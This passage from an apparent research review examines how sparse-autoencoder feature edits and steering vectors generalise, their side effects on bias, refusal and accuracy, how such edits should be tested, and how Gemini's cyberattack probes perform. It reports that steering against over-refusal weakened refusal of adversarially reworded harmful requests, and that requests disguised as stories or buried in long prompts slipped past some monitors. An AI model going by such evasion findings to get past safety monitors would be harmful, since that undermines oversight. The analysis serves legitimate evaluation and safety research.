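$$p\,(1-t)\,c_{\text{miss}}+(1-p)\,f\,c_{\text{alarm}}$$

He assumed that 2% of drafts contain an error, that a missed error costs \$50 and that a false alarm costs \$0.42. Errors then cost \$1,000 per 1,000 drafts without a monitor, and a monitor with a high threshold reduces the total to about \$9. But the tests measured whether a feature fires when its name is the correct answer, not whether it fires when the model makes a mistake. The model made almost no mistakes on these sentences. The formula is useful, but estimating the saving requires a value of $t$ measured on cases where the model is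 wrong.

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* distinguishes between value-like and pointer-like features, a distinction that may help explain which effects carry over. A value-like feature carries the same information in many contexts. For example, a feature for Paris may be relevant to a question about the capital of France and to a comparison of tourist destinations. A pointer-like feature supports a particular function, whatever the information involved. An edit to a pointer-like feature could lose its effect when a new prompt doesn't require that function, even if the topic stays the same.

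Choosing the dictionary with the lowest reconstruction error may not help either. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) compared 15 dictionaries that contained features resembling the mechanism its researchers wanted to control. All 15 steered the model better than a random direction, but only two did better than a difference of means, and reconstruction error did not indicate which two. The model doesn't process language, so this is only indirect evidence about text.

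More generally, *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that causal interpretations of SAE features often no longer hold when the data change. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that control over a behaviour doesn't show how the model represents the concept. An edit that works on the data used to select the feature may therefore act through a mechanism that the model uses only on that data.

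### Writing French and understanding it

An edit can also appear to remove an ability when it only changes what the model writes. The output language is a convenient test case because a single feature can strongly affect it. In *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025), researchers chose features in two Gemma models by comparing activations on English with those on Chinese, Japanese, Spanish and French. Changing one feature at one layer switched the output to the target language in up to 90% of cases.

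*Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* (2026) reports that ablating a single French feature in Gemma 3 suppressed the model's French output but left its comprehension of French and its accuracy on MMLU intact. The abstract gives no figures, so it is unclear how completely the French output stopped or how demanding the comprehension test was.

If a researcher tuned this edit on requests for French text, it would seem to have removed French from the model, but it might make no difference when users asked for English summaries of French documents. That would suit a company that wants its chatbot to reply only in English, but not someone who hoped to remove dangerous knowledge, because a model that no longer writes about a subject could still use what it knows to answer a related question. The refusal experiment leaves a similar gap, because Kissane and colleagues measured whether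 the edited model refused, not whether it still recognised the requests as harmful.

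## Side effects outside the data used for tuning

An edit that works as intended on new data can still have harmful side effects that the developers' test data doesn't reveal. In 2024, Anthropic found that steering SAE features could change a model's answers on unrelated topics, even at strengths that preserved its general knowledge. In a 2026 study of steering vectors, the edited models still refused plainly worded harmful requests but became less likely to refuse adversarially reworded ones.

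### Twenty-nine features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic chose 29 features related to social bias and political views from its 34-million-feature SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, a model now long outdated. The researchers added each feature's direction at nine strengths between −20 and 20 and measured accuracy on MMLU and on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions. For all 29 features, MMLU accuracy stayed largely intact between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply at more extreme strengths. Results on PubMedQA were similar.

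Within this range, they measured bias on BBQ, a benchmark covering nine kinds of social bias, and political opinions with multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration. The gender-bias feature raised age bias even more than gender bias, and some political features had side effects too. The table shows how the shares of political answers changed, apparently in percentage points, as the strength rose from −5 to 5.

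| Feature, by its label | Change on the related topic | Change on another topic |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition to abortion | Anti-abortion answers +50 | Anti-immigration answers +21.6 |
| Immigrants taking jobs | Anti-immigration answers +3.9 | – |

The anti-abortion feature moved the immigration answers more than five times as far as the immigration feature did. None of these changes would have shown up in MMLU accuracy, which was used to set the range of strengths.

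Amplifying the "neutrality and impartiality" feature or the "multiple perspectives" feature tended to lower bias in all nine BBQ categories. At a strength of 5, amplifying "multiple perspectives" cut the age-bias score by 17% and the disability-bias score by 7% without reducing accuracy on BBQ. Amplifying "neutrality and impartiality" slightly reduced accuracy.

Anthropic identified these two features by testing all 29 on BBQ, so their measured effects may be somewhat exaggerated, although luck alone is unlikely to explain the consistency across nine categories. For many BBQ questions, the correct answer is that the text doesn't provide enough information. A feature that makes the model reluctant to commit to an answer would lower the bias score on these questions, but it could also make the model evasive when a user needs a definite answer. Testing the features on open-ended questions with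 clear answers would show whether this happens.

### Why a feature's texts can mislead

The anti-abortion feature did not appear to activate on text about immigration, but Anthropic's edit added the feature's direction to the whole prompt, including tokens where the feature would normally be inactive.

An SAE also uses different numbers to detect a feature and to write it back. Let $w$ be the feature's encoder weights, $d$ its direction and $B$ the model's preference for an answer. For a small strength $c$,

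$$\text{input to the feature}=w\cdot v+b_{\text{enc}},\qquad \text{effect}\approx c\,\nabla B(v)\cdot d$$

The gradient $\nabla B(v)$ depends on the later layers, which play no part in deciding when the feature fires.

Adding a feature's direction can affect answers on a topic where the feature never fires. In an invented example, an activation has three coordinates, for conservative opinion, abortion and competition for jobs, and the gradient of the anti-immigration answer's score is $(1,0,0.2)$. An anti-abortion feature with encoder weights $(0,1,0)$ responds only to abortion, but if its direction is $(0.6,0.8,0)$, adding it at strength 5 raises the score by 3. Adding a feature for competition over jobs, with direction $(0,0,1)$, at the same strength raises the score by only 1.

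A feature's label describes a topic, but not necessarily the direction in which the feature pushes the model. The immigration feature fired on text about the idea that immigrants take jobs from native workers. That text could come from both people who make this claim and people who reject it, which may be why amplifying the feature had so little effect on the model's opinions.

Prompts can have similar side effects. In the appendix to *Evaluating Feature Steering*, Durmus and colleagues (2024) told the model either that it generally supported abortion rights or that it generally opposed abortion. The share of anti-abortion answers was 12.8% with the first instruction and 83.0% with the second. The share of anti-immigration answers also rose, from 16.3% to 51.5%, which was about half the increase for abortion. With the anti-abortion feature, the change on immigration was 43% of the change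 on abortion. The model may therefore link these opinions however a developer tries to change them. If so, a better dictionary would not remove the whole side effect.

### What multiple-choice tests miss

A multiple-choice test records which option the model picks, but not what it would write without fixed options. Durmus and colleagues asked Claude to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and" with the gender-bias feature steered at different strengths. Without steering, Claude offered six completions, using both "he" and "she". At strength 5, which was still within the range that preserved MMLU accuracy, it gave one completion with "she" and explained that most nurses have historically been women. At strength 12, it ignored the sentence and wrote about schoolteachers.

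*A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* recommends testing edits on open-ended questions, longer conversations and tasks where a model acts as an agent. It also warns that many steering studies either don't measure the loss of general performance or underestimate it.

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire that turns a request such as "be funny" into an edit. The tool generates examples with and without the behaviour, finds SAE features that distinguish them, and sets the value of each one. It therefore selects features using examples of a style, but the paper tested the edits on 171 MMLU exam questions, which models answered after writing out their reasoning.

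The experiment tested 14 behaviours in two Llama models and compared Auto Steer with asking for the behaviour in the prompt. GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly the behaviour appeared and how coherent the reasoning was, both out of 5.

| Model and method | Behaviour | Coherence | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, no change | 2.78 | 4.6 | 64.1% |
| 8B, prompt | 2.98 | 4.6 | 66.2% |
| 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.2 | 46.3% |
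| 8B, both | 3.86 | 2.5 | 52.9% |
| 70B, no change | 3.09 | 4.9 | 85.5% |
| 70B, prompt | 3.11 | 4.9 | 86.9% |
| 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.9 | 73.4% |
| 70B, both | 3.33 | 4.4 | 79.0% |

Auto Steer lowered accuracy by 18 points in the smaller model and 12 in the larger one, whereas Karvonen and Marks's affine edits lowered MMLU scores by at most 3.7 points. The loss also varied widely between behaviours. In the 8B model, accuracy was 60.8% when the edit targeted concise answers but 24.7% when it targeted educational ones, which is about the same as guessing among four options.

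Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting gives the best overall balance. Prompting preserved accuracy but barely changed the average behaviour score, especially in the 70B model, where it rose by 0.02. A fairer comparison would measure accuracy when prompting and feature edits change the behaviour by the same amount.

The study tested only Auto Steer's default strength, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding that weaker edits can preserve accuracy. Part of the measured drop in accuracy may also be due to formatting, because answers without the required tag were counted as wrong. However, answers missing the tag usually had incoherent reasoning too.

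### Steering against over-refusal

Over-refusal is a model's habit of declining harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, steered four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to reduce it. Besides the intended effect, they made three checks:

- **General specificity** asks whether the model keeps its general abilities. They measured fluency and accuracy on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems.
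- **Control specificity** asks whether closely related behaviour stays the same. Here, the model should still refuse requests that really are harmful.
- **Robustness specificity** asks whether that related behaviour also stays the same when the inputs shift. Here, the model should still refuse harmful requests after adversarial rewording.

They tested five ways of building the edit, from a difference of means to directions learned by training. For the four with adjustable strength, they chose the strength that best increased compliance with harmless requests while limiting compliance with harmful ones. The harmful requests used to choose the strength were all plainly worded.

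The edits mostly preserved general abilities. The clearest exception was one trained vector in Qwen 7B, which lowered MMLU accuracy from 62% to 33%. The edits also mostly preserved refusal of plainly worded harmful requests, where the largest drop was 0.10 on a safety scale from 0 to 1. But robustness to reworded requests fell by 0.05 to 0.30 with all five methods in all four models. In Llama 8B, for example, the difference-of-means edit lowered the safety score from 0.97 to 0.93 on plainly worded harmful requests and from 0.55 to 0.27 on reworded ones.

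The same edit still had its intended effect on a second, harder set of harmless requests, raising Llama 8B's compliance from 43% to 58%. It would have passed a transfer test that measured only over-refusal.

Goyal and Daumé attribute the loss to where the requests lie in activation space. Plainly worded harmful requests have activations far from those of harmless ones, but adversarial rewording moves them closer. An edit that pushes activations toward compliance can then make the model comply with the reworded requests as well. The evidence is a two-dimensional plot of the activations, so it supports this explanation but doesn't prove it.

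An edit could have side effects that don't appear in the tuning data. For example, suppose a model refuses any request whose projection onto a "harmless" direction is below 2, and the edit adds 1 to every projection.

| Request | Before | After | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, but refused | 1.5 | 2.5 | Now answered |
| Harmful, plainly worded | −4 | −3 | Still refused |
| Harmful, reworded | 1.2 | 2.2 | Now answered |

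A developer who tuned this edit on plainly worded requests could raise the strength almost to 6 before any harmful request received an answer.

Robustness fell by similar amounts whether or not the examples used to build the vectors included harmful requests paired with refusals, perhaps because these examples were also plainly worded. Tuning on reworded requests might help, but Goyal and Daumé warn that the result may not carry over to new kinds of rewording.

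In their second experiment, which had no adversary, they steered models to follow a passage that contradicted what the models had learned in training. In Llama 8B, the difference-of-means edit raised accuracy with these passages from 35% to 52%, and accuracy without a passage barely changed (49% to 48%). But when the passage was on a related topic and didn't answer the question, accuracy fell from 46% to 25%. One such passage named the 1996 winner of a basketball championship when the question was about 1994. The edit had made the model rely on passages more, including those it should have ignored. This matters for systems that give a model search results, which often include irrelevant text.

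These experiments used steering vectors, not SAE features. According to *STR* (2026), which proposes a method for reducing side effects, earlier work found that steering harmless SAE features can also weaken a model's safeguards.

Fine-tuning a model may also make edits less precise. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, a 2025 workshop paper by Raedler, Li and colleagues, compared steering against social stereotypes in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotypical outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but mostly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned ones, and aggregate scores hid the difference. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning concentrates activations in fewer directions, which would make it harder to change one behaviour without affecting others. If so, a developer who tunes an edit on a base model should repeat the side-effect tests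 after fine-tuning.

### Forecasting side effects

Testing every feature on every kind of text would be expensive, so researchers have tried to predict which edits will cause trouble. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, studied 300 SAE features in each of four models. He added each feature's direction to the last token of short passages from Wikipedia and measured how consistently it changed the model's output. If $\Delta\ell_i$ is the change in the logits on passage $i$ and $\overline{\Delta\ell}$ is the average change over $n$ passages, the feature's signed stability is

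$$S=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos\big(\Delta\ell_i,\overline{\Delta\ell}\big)$$

A score of 1 means the edit pushes the output in the same direction on every passage. To measure side effects, he also counted the SAE features in a later layer that changed by more than a small threshold.

He predicted these results from statistics that require no steering, including how close a feature's direction is to others in the dictionary, how often it fires together with other features, and how strongly its direction affects the output weights. He fitted a regression to some of the features and tested its predictions on the rest. The table gives the rank correlations between predicted and measured values. He also used new passages to compare features predicted to be clean with features predicted to be messy, dividing the collateral count by the size of the effect on the output. The last column shows what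 improved in this comparison.

| Model | Signed stability | Collateral count | Improvement on new passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.55 | 0.56 | Both |
| Pythia-70M | 0.59 | 0.61 | Stability only |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.40 | 0.38 | Collateral only, by 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.63 | Collateral only, by 26% |

The predictions are good enough to narrow down a list of candidates, but not to approve an individual feature. The most useful statistic also differed between models. *Look Before You Steer* suggests flagging features in crowded parts of the dictionary, because steering them may also activate their neighbours. Duan found that crowding was the best single predictor of collateral effects in GPT-2, but not in the other three models. When he used a dictionary four times as wide for Llama, the benefit of screening became less consistent and shifted from collateral effects to stability.

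The comparison on new passages also used the absolute value of each cosine, which can hide an edit's opposite effects on different passages. Suppose an edit changes the output by $(1,0)$ on one passage and $(-0.5,0)$ on another. The average change is $(0.25,0)$, and the two changes have cosines of 1 and −1 with it. Averaging the cosines gives a signed stability of 0, but averaging their absolute values gives an absolute stability of 1. The new passages also came from Wikipedia, so the study doesn't show whether the predictions hold for other kinds of text. And a change in later SAE features is only a rough substitute for a change in behaviour that a user would notice.

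Two other projects measure side effects on behaviour. The benchmark *SteeringControl* (2025) steers one behaviour at a time and measures unintended changes in others. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) did this for 67 behaviours in two Gemma 3 models and one Qwen 2.5 model, then tried to predict the results. They used six sets of prompts, including coding, emotional support and borderline-harmful requests, because a side effect can appear only where the prompt gives the affected behaviour a chance to occur. Another language model scored every answer on all 67 behaviours.

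Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, typically of 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4. About 64% of the variation followed a single pattern, in which steering made answers either more elaborate or more terse. A developer who checks the length and detail of answers may therefore detect several side effects at once. But about half of the significant effects remained largely unchanged after the researchers removed this pattern.

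Side effects were often asymmetric. In the smaller Gemma model, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Cosine similarity between steering vectors can't predict this asymmetry, because it is the same in both directions. It explained at most 19% of the variance in side effects, and the best of several similar measures explained 23%.

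Ong and colleagues instead estimated from unsteered text how a change at one layer affects a later layer. They applied this estimate to the steering vector and used linear probes to predict which behaviours would increase or decrease. The method predicted the correct direction for 68–78% of the major side effects it flagged. Such forecasts can help a developer decide what to test first, but the measurements average over all six sets of prompts, which can hide opposite effects in, say, coding and emotional support.

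Developers sometimes check whether an edit is safe by comparing its direction with the refusal direction. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between this similarity and the edit's measured effect on refusal. One of Goyal and Daumé's five methods removes part of the edit's overlap with the direction for refusing harmful requests. This method largely preserved refusal of plainly worded requests but still weakened refusal of reworded ones in all four models.

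## How the generalisation of a feature edit is tested

Much of the debate about whether SAE features can steer a model rests on one benchmark, AxBench. It takes the instructions for tuning an edit and those for testing it from the same dataset, so a good score shows only that the edit works on new prompts of a similar kind. To find out whether the edit works on other text, researchers need to fix the feature and the strength, then test them on datasets that are progressively less like the data used to choose them.

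### What AxBench measures

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested concept detection and steering at two layers of Gemma 2 2B and two of Gemma 2 9B. For each layer, it sampled 500 concepts from the automatically written labels of Gemma Scope features. The detection task is to recognise passages that contain the concept. The steering task is to make the model include the concept in its answers to ordinary instructions, such as a request for a recipe.

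A language model rates each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 on how well it includes the concept ($C$), how well it relates to the instruction ($I$) and how fluent it is ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$S=\frac{3}{1/C+1/I+1/F}$$

If any rating is 0, the overall score is 0. A fluent, relevant answer that includes the concept only awkwardly is rated 1, 2 and 2 and scores 1.5, while the same answer without the concept scores 0. The lowest nonzero score is 1, so a method that averages 0.165 must have scored 0 on at least five in six answers.

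Wu and colleagues drew ten instructions per concept from Alpaca-Eval and generated answers at 14 edit strengths. They chose the strength that scored best on five of the instructions and reported its score on the other five, so that a strength that did well by chance would not inflate the result. But five answers per strength is a small sample for choosing among 14, and a poor choice lowers the score of any method that works only in a narrow range of strengths.

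The table gives averages over the four layers. Detection is the area under the ROC curve, and steering is the overall score from 0 to 2.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
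| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Wu and colleagues concluded that even simple baselines beat SAEs. Using labelled examples to choose the SAE feature greatly improved detection but did not improve steering, and linear probes were among the best methods for detection and the worst for steering. Wu and colleagues attributed part of the SAEs' poor result to the feature labels, which tend to describe single tokens and miss abstract concepts.

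The benchmark measures how well a method adds a concept to short answers, so it provides little evidence about edits meant to remove a bias. Its ranking also does not include a random direction for comparison.

### Three replies on the same benchmark

Arad and colleagues kept the benchmark and filtered out features with low output scores, which measure how much amplifying a feature promotes its own tokens. Their improvement looks larger when compared with the original AxBench scores than with their own scores before filtering:

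| Gemma 2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features that pass the filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting, Wu and colleagues | 1.075 | 1.072 |

At layer 31, the score rose from 0.140 to 0.470, and three-quarters of that increase appeared before any filtering. Rerunning the test without filtering nearly tripled the score, a bigger change than many of the differences between methods in AxBench. Arad and colleagues suggest that their sample of instructions may have differed, or that the judge's ratings may be unstable.

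The filtered average also covers fewer concepts. Suppose SAE features score 1.0 on four concepts and 0 on six. Their average is 0.4, but it becomes 1.0 if a filter removes the six failures. A method that scores 0.6 on all ten concepts would then look worse, although only that method helps a user who needs one of the six removed concepts. A fair comparison would score every method on the concepts that pass the filter and report how many fail.

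Arad and colleagues also ran a test in which the models continued 50 sentence openings, which were unlike the prompts in AxBench. Features with higher output scores again steered better. However, this result was partly built into the measure of success, because the measure counted the tokens that the feature's direction should promote, and the output score uses the same list.

In October 2025, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, proposed a different way to select features. They trained 90 SAEs on three models and measured how much amplifying a feature changes the model's confidence in its next token. In their experiments this reduces to

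$$\Delta C=-\log p_{\text{edited}}+\log p_{\text{original}}$$

where each $p$ is the probability of the most likely token. If that probability rises from 0.2 to 0.5, $\Delta C$ is about −0.92. Features with large positive or negative values count as promising. The measure ignores which token becomes more or less likely, so a feature that makes the model repeat one irrelevant word could also rank highly.

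Wang and colleagues report a 52.52% improvement over selection by output score. Their average scores imply less:

| Model | Output score | Confidence change | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.233 | 0.328 | 41% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.292 | 0.399 | 37% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.255 | 0.289 | 13% |

These gains average about 30%. The higher figure may be an average of each SAE's percentage gain, which would give great weight to SAEs that started near zero. For example, an SAE that improves from 0.05 to 0.15 gains 200% but still steers badly.

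They also formed several sets of top-ranked features for each SAE, some with only a few features, scored each set on AxBench, and kept the best one. Reporting the same score they used to choose the set exaggerates the improvement. Scoring the chosen sets on new instructions would show by how much.

A more robust finding comes from all 90 SAEs, before any were selected. SAEs whose features were easier to describe tended to be better for steering, but the relationship was weak (Kendall rank correlation of 0.30). If we ignore ties, the SAE with the more describable features was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

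In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen used different labels, the tags on posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums. They matched SAE features in Gemma 2 9B to these tags, dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts, and kept the 50 best matches that also passed a threshold on the output score. They then tested each feature at 20 strengths on 20 Alpaca-Eval instructions, using cross-validation to separate tuning from testing.

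On several forums, the features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. The paper's title states that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. They did outperform a difference of means, but prompting still did better than the SAEs. The comparison with LoRA is also uneven, because LoRA was scored on AxBench's original concepts and the SAEs on new tags. A tag such as "baseball" is easier to work into an answer than many automatic labels, and prompting also improved with the new tags. Running LoRA on the same tags would show how much of the SAEs' improvement came from easier concepts.

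Better labels still seem to explain part of the improvement. On the concept rating alone, SAE features came close to prompting, whereas features with automatic labels had fallen well short. Dropping the output score from the selection made only a modest difference. Jørgensen and Hansen also say that AxBench used one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues report choosing a strength for each concept, so the way strengths were chosen probably does not explain the improvement.

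All three replies used Alpaca-Eval instructions for their AxBench scores. Jørgensen and Hansen's result shows that a choice of feature can carry over, since the features they chose on forum posts still worked when the model answered instructions. They also tuned their selection procedure on seven forums and one layer, then applied it to four other forums and another layer. But they set each feature's strength on Alpaca-Eval, and none of the replies tested a tuned strength on a different kind of text.

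### A test in four stages

A fuller test would move from the selection data towards actual use. For an edit that should stop a hiring model from favouring applicants of one race, the stages could be:

1. **Held-out examples from the same template.** New names, grades and jobs fill the same sentences. Failure here means that the edit fits only the examples used to build it.
2. **New templates.** Researchers change the wording, the layout and the way the text signals race, first one at a time and then together. Nguyen and Tan's switch from running text to lists changed several things at once, which made the failure hard to explain.
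3. **Real documents.** Researchers take actual résumés and change only the name. These differ from templates in length and detail, and race may be correlated with other information in them.
4. **Logged or live traffic.** Researchers use the applications that an employer actually receives, in their natural proportions and with the employer's own instructions.

Before the first stage, researchers should settle on the feature, layer, strength and any neutral value. If they adjust the strength after seeing the results on résumés, those résumés become selection data and the third stage needs new ones. They can also fit a second edit on each new dataset for comparison. If the refitted edit works where the original fails, the method works but the original selection data were too narrow. If both fail, collecting more varied selection data may not help.

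Logged traffic is the safer way to start the fourth stage. Researchers can run old applications through the model with and without the edit, and nobody receives the edited model's decisions. This works less well for conversations, because the user's later messages respond to the original model's answers and may not fit after an edited reply. A live trial, which randomly assigns users to the edited or the original model, avoids this problem but exposes some of them to any harm the edit causes.

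At each stage, researchers should report the effect for every subgroup, along with overall behaviour, since a model that rejects everyone has no racial gap. They should also repeat Goyal and Daumé's three checks on side effects, and run the same baselines each time. The next table shows why, using invented racial gaps in percentage points:

| Stage | No edit | Edit | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
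| Same template | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| New templates | 10 | 3 | 9 |
| Real résumés | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| Logged applications | 8 | 5 | 5 |

On logged applications, the edit still reduces the gap by 3 points, but the last column shows that a random direction does just as well, so the reduction is not evidence of partial success. The edit's advantage over a random direction falls from 8 points to zero.

### Random directions, prompts and deleted words

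A random direction tests whether any disturbance of the activations would have the same effect. One is not enough, because random edits vary. If researchers try $N$ random directions and $k$ of them do at least as well as the real edit, the probability of such a good result by chance is about

$$p=\frac{k+1}{N+1}$$

With 99 random directions, none of which matches the edit, $p$ is 0.01.

The random edits should also be the same size as the real edit. When steering adds a fixed multiple of a direction, the random edit can add the same multiple of a random direction. Ablation removes whatever lies along a direction, so the size of the edit depends on the direction. In an activation with 2,048 numbers, a random direction accounts for only 1/2,048 of the squared length on average, while a concept direction may account for far more. Ablating the random direction would then barely change the activation,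 making the real edit look good by comparison. It is fairer to move the activation along the random direction by the distance the real edit would have moved it.

Comparing an edit with prompting shows whether the edit is worth the trouble. Researchers should write the prompt using the selection data and then leave it unchanged, as they do with the edit. In AxBench, a language model wrote each prompt from the concept's label, without tuning on the test instructions, and prompting still outperformed the edits. A prompt can also lose its effect in a new setting, as Karvonen and Marks found with anti-bias instructions, so results on simple examples aren't enough to compare it with the edit.

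A feature edit can be compared with a baseline that deletes a few obvious cue words from the text, which for résumés would be names, pronouns and titles. This comparison tests whether the feature responds to more than these cues. On biographies, deleting words worked as well as the feature-editing method SHIFT. To show that its feature captures more, an edit has to beat the baseline on documents that reveal race or gender in other ways.

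### How many pairs a test needs

Small tests can easily miss a bias that matters in use. Suppose researchers want to know whether an edited model still treats two names differently. They run each application under both names, and the decisions differ in 5% of pairs. In 3% of pairs only the first name gets a "Yes", and in 2% only the second does, so the acceptance rates differ by 1 percentage point. Researchers can learn which name the model favours only from the 5% of pairs where the decisions differ.

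Let $q$ be the share of pairs that disagree and $\delta$ the difference in acceptance rates. The number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a two-sided test at the 5% level, is approximately

$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{q}+0.84\sqrt{q-\delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}$$

For $q=0.05$ and $\delta=0.01$, this gives about 3,900 pairs. Around 196 of them would disagree, with about 118 favouring the first name and 78 the second. The required number changes quickly with the size of the difference:

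| Pairs that disagree | Difference to detect | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 points | about 980 |
| 5% | 1 point | about 3,900 |
| 10% | 1 point | about 7,800 |

Karvonen and Marks had 111 résumés, each of which gave two pairs of versions that differed only in race. If the decisions differed within 5% of the 222 pairs, a single test would reliably detect only differences of about 4 percentage points or more. Averaging over four anti-bias instructions helps, but not as much as having four times as many résumés would, because the same résumé tends to produce similar decisions under each instruction.

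Reusing documents can greatly reduce how much information each pair adds. If each of 1,000 résumés appears in four pairs, and the results for the same résumé have a correlation of 0.5, the 4,000 pairs provide only as much information as $4{,}000/(1+3\times0.5)=1{,}600$ independent ones. Similarly, ten thousand profiles in one template give a precise estimate of the effect in that template, but they count as only one observation for estimating how the effect varies between templates.

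Testing whether the edit reduced the gap takes more data than testing whether a gap remains. It requires four decisions per application, one for each of the two names with the edit and one for each without it. If the decisions for the two names differ in 5% of applications, both with and without the edit, and the two gaps vary independently, detecting a 1-percentage-point reduction takes about 7,800 applications. Fewer are needed if the same applications tend to produce differing decisions before and after the edit.

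A live trial can't compare the same application under two names, because each applicant has one name and gets one decision. With acceptance rates near 50%, detecting a 1-percentage-point difference between two groups takes about 39,000 applicants in each group. The groups may also differ in their qualifications, which makes the difference harder to attribute to race. Logged applications with changed names are therefore better for measuring bias, while live trials are better for finding out how people respond to the edited model.

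### Reweighting to natural frequencies

Random sampling is inefficient for rare subgroups. If a subgroup makes up 2% of applications, researchers would have to draw about 195,000 at random to get 3,900 from that subgroup. They can instead draw 3,900 from each group, measure the edit's effect in each, and weight the results by each group's share of all applications.

The weighted average can hide harm to a rare group. If the edit reduces the racial gap by 6 points in 98% of applications but increases it by 3 points in the 2% from people changing careers, the weighted average is still a reduction of 5.82 points. The report on the test should therefore include the results for both subgroups.

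Reweighting can't make up for a shortage of examples from common groups. Suppose a selection dataset has 1,000 short forms and 100 essays, but 95% of the natural text consists of essays. After reweighting, the 100 essays largely determine the answer. If single results vary equally in both groups, the 1,100 examples are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{0.05^2/1{,}000+0.95^2/100}\approx111$$

examples drawn at random from the natural mix. Reporting this effective number next to the total would warn readers that a large dataset contains little relevant evidence.

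AxBench includes one test at natural concept frequencies, which covers detection but not steering. Wu and colleagues added 3,600 passages without the concept, so only about 1% of passages contained it. At the earlier layer of the 2B model, the F1 score fell from 0.77 to 0.28 for SAE features and from 0.92 to 0.71 for a difference of means. They chose a new threshold for the rare-concept data, and a threshold fixed on balanced data could have given lower scores.

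### Withholding an edit

The paper on steering CLIP proposed skipping an edit when the SAE reconstructs an input badly. For a language model, researchers could compute the unexplained share of the variance,

$$e=\frac{\sum_t\|v_t-\hat v_t\|^2}{\sum_t\|v_t-\bar v\|^2}$$

where $t$ runs over the tokens of the document, $\hat v_t$ is the SAE's reconstruction and $\bar v$ is an average activation. They would apply the edit only if $e$ is below a threshold, which they could set so that 95% of the selection data pass.

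The threshold has to stay fixed in all four stages, and the results should include the documents it excludes. Suppose 95% of profiles pass but only 60% of real résumés do. If the edit narrows the gap by 9 points on the résumés that pass, the overall gap narrows by only $0.6\times9=5.4$ points, provided the original gap is the same for résumés that pass and those that don't. The excluded 40% still get the original model's decisions, so the developer needs another safeguard for them, such as an instruction or a human reviewer.

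For a fairness edit, the check could lead to unequal treatment. Two copies of a résumé that differ only in the name might have unexplained shares of 0.29 and 0.31 because the SAE reconstructs one name better than the other. With a threshold of 0.30, the edit would apply to only one copy, which could create a gap where none existed. Computing $e$ on a copy without the name would prevent this, as long as nothing else in the résumé reveals the applicant's group.

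An edit may not work even on inputs that pass the check. Kissane and colleagues' web-trained SAE, for example, reconstructed chats fairly well but had no close match for refusal. Researchers should test whether the edit works better on inputs that pass than on those that fail. If it works equally well on both, the check only reduces the number of inputs that benefit.

### Monitors in Gemini

The best evidence from a deployed system concerns monitors, which read activations without changing them. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks from the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google has since deployed such probes in public versions of Gemini.

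To test how probes handle changes in the data, the researchers trained most of them on short prompts and tested them on long ones, on conversations with several turns, and on requests that another model had disguised as part of a story. The harmless short prompts were samples of real traffic with personal details removed, and the training and test samples came from different Google products. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, most of which were computer code that the researchers had added.

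The table shows the share of attacks that each probe missed and the share of harmless long prompts that it flagged.

| Probe | Missed, short | Missed, long | Missed, disguised | Flagged, harmless long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 35.5% | 1.2% |
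| Attention, highest average in a short window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Attention, highest single tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 44.0% |

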